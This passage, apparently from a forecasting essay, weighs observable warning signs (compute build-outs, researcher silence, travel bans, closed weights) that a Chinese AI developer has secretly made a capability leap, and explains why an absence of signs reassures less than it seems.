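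| 5. Data centres and power | One Chinese developer gets a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about a gigawatt | A year or more before the model | 3 | 8% |
| 6. Silence | Most senior researchers at a leading developer publish nothing and attend no conferences for six months | Uncertain | 2 | 6% |
| 7. Travel limits and closed models | Beijing bars a whole research team from leaving, or three of the five leading developers stop releasing weights | Uncertain | 1.2 | 4% |

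By scaling01's trend line, the first threshold would be an ECI score of about 168 in March 2027. Reaching it would not prove a leap, because a model can excel at the subjects in two sets of tests and be weak elsewhere. The fourth row's threshold of eight attempts is one more than the best American model managed in the summer of 2026, so it should rise as American models improve. Multiplying all the ratios together would be a mistake, because a state project would probably produce the third, fifth and sixth signs at once.

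Falling share prices and newspaper headlines are not on the list because they follow from the other signs and appear too often in ordinary periods to be useful signs themselves.

### What could stay hidden

A finished model can exist for some time before outsiders hear of it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company announced it on 7 April. If an American company with many commercial partners can wait six weeks to announce a model, a Chinese company under state protection could probably wait longer.

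A much better algorithm would be even harder to detect. It could run on chips that a developer already owns, in a building that analysts have already counted, without using an unusual amount of electricity. Only a few dozen people might know about it. The theft of an American model could also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Outsiders also can't see what China's leaders intend, and those intentions may change before any chips move.

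This limits how much an absence of signs can reassure us. Suppose a quarter of all leaps would produce none of the signs on the list. Even if the signs never appeared without a leap, seeing none of them would lower the forecast only from 3% to about 0.8%. The earlier figure of 0.05% came from treating the four missing signs as independent, but a well-kept secret would suppress all of them together.
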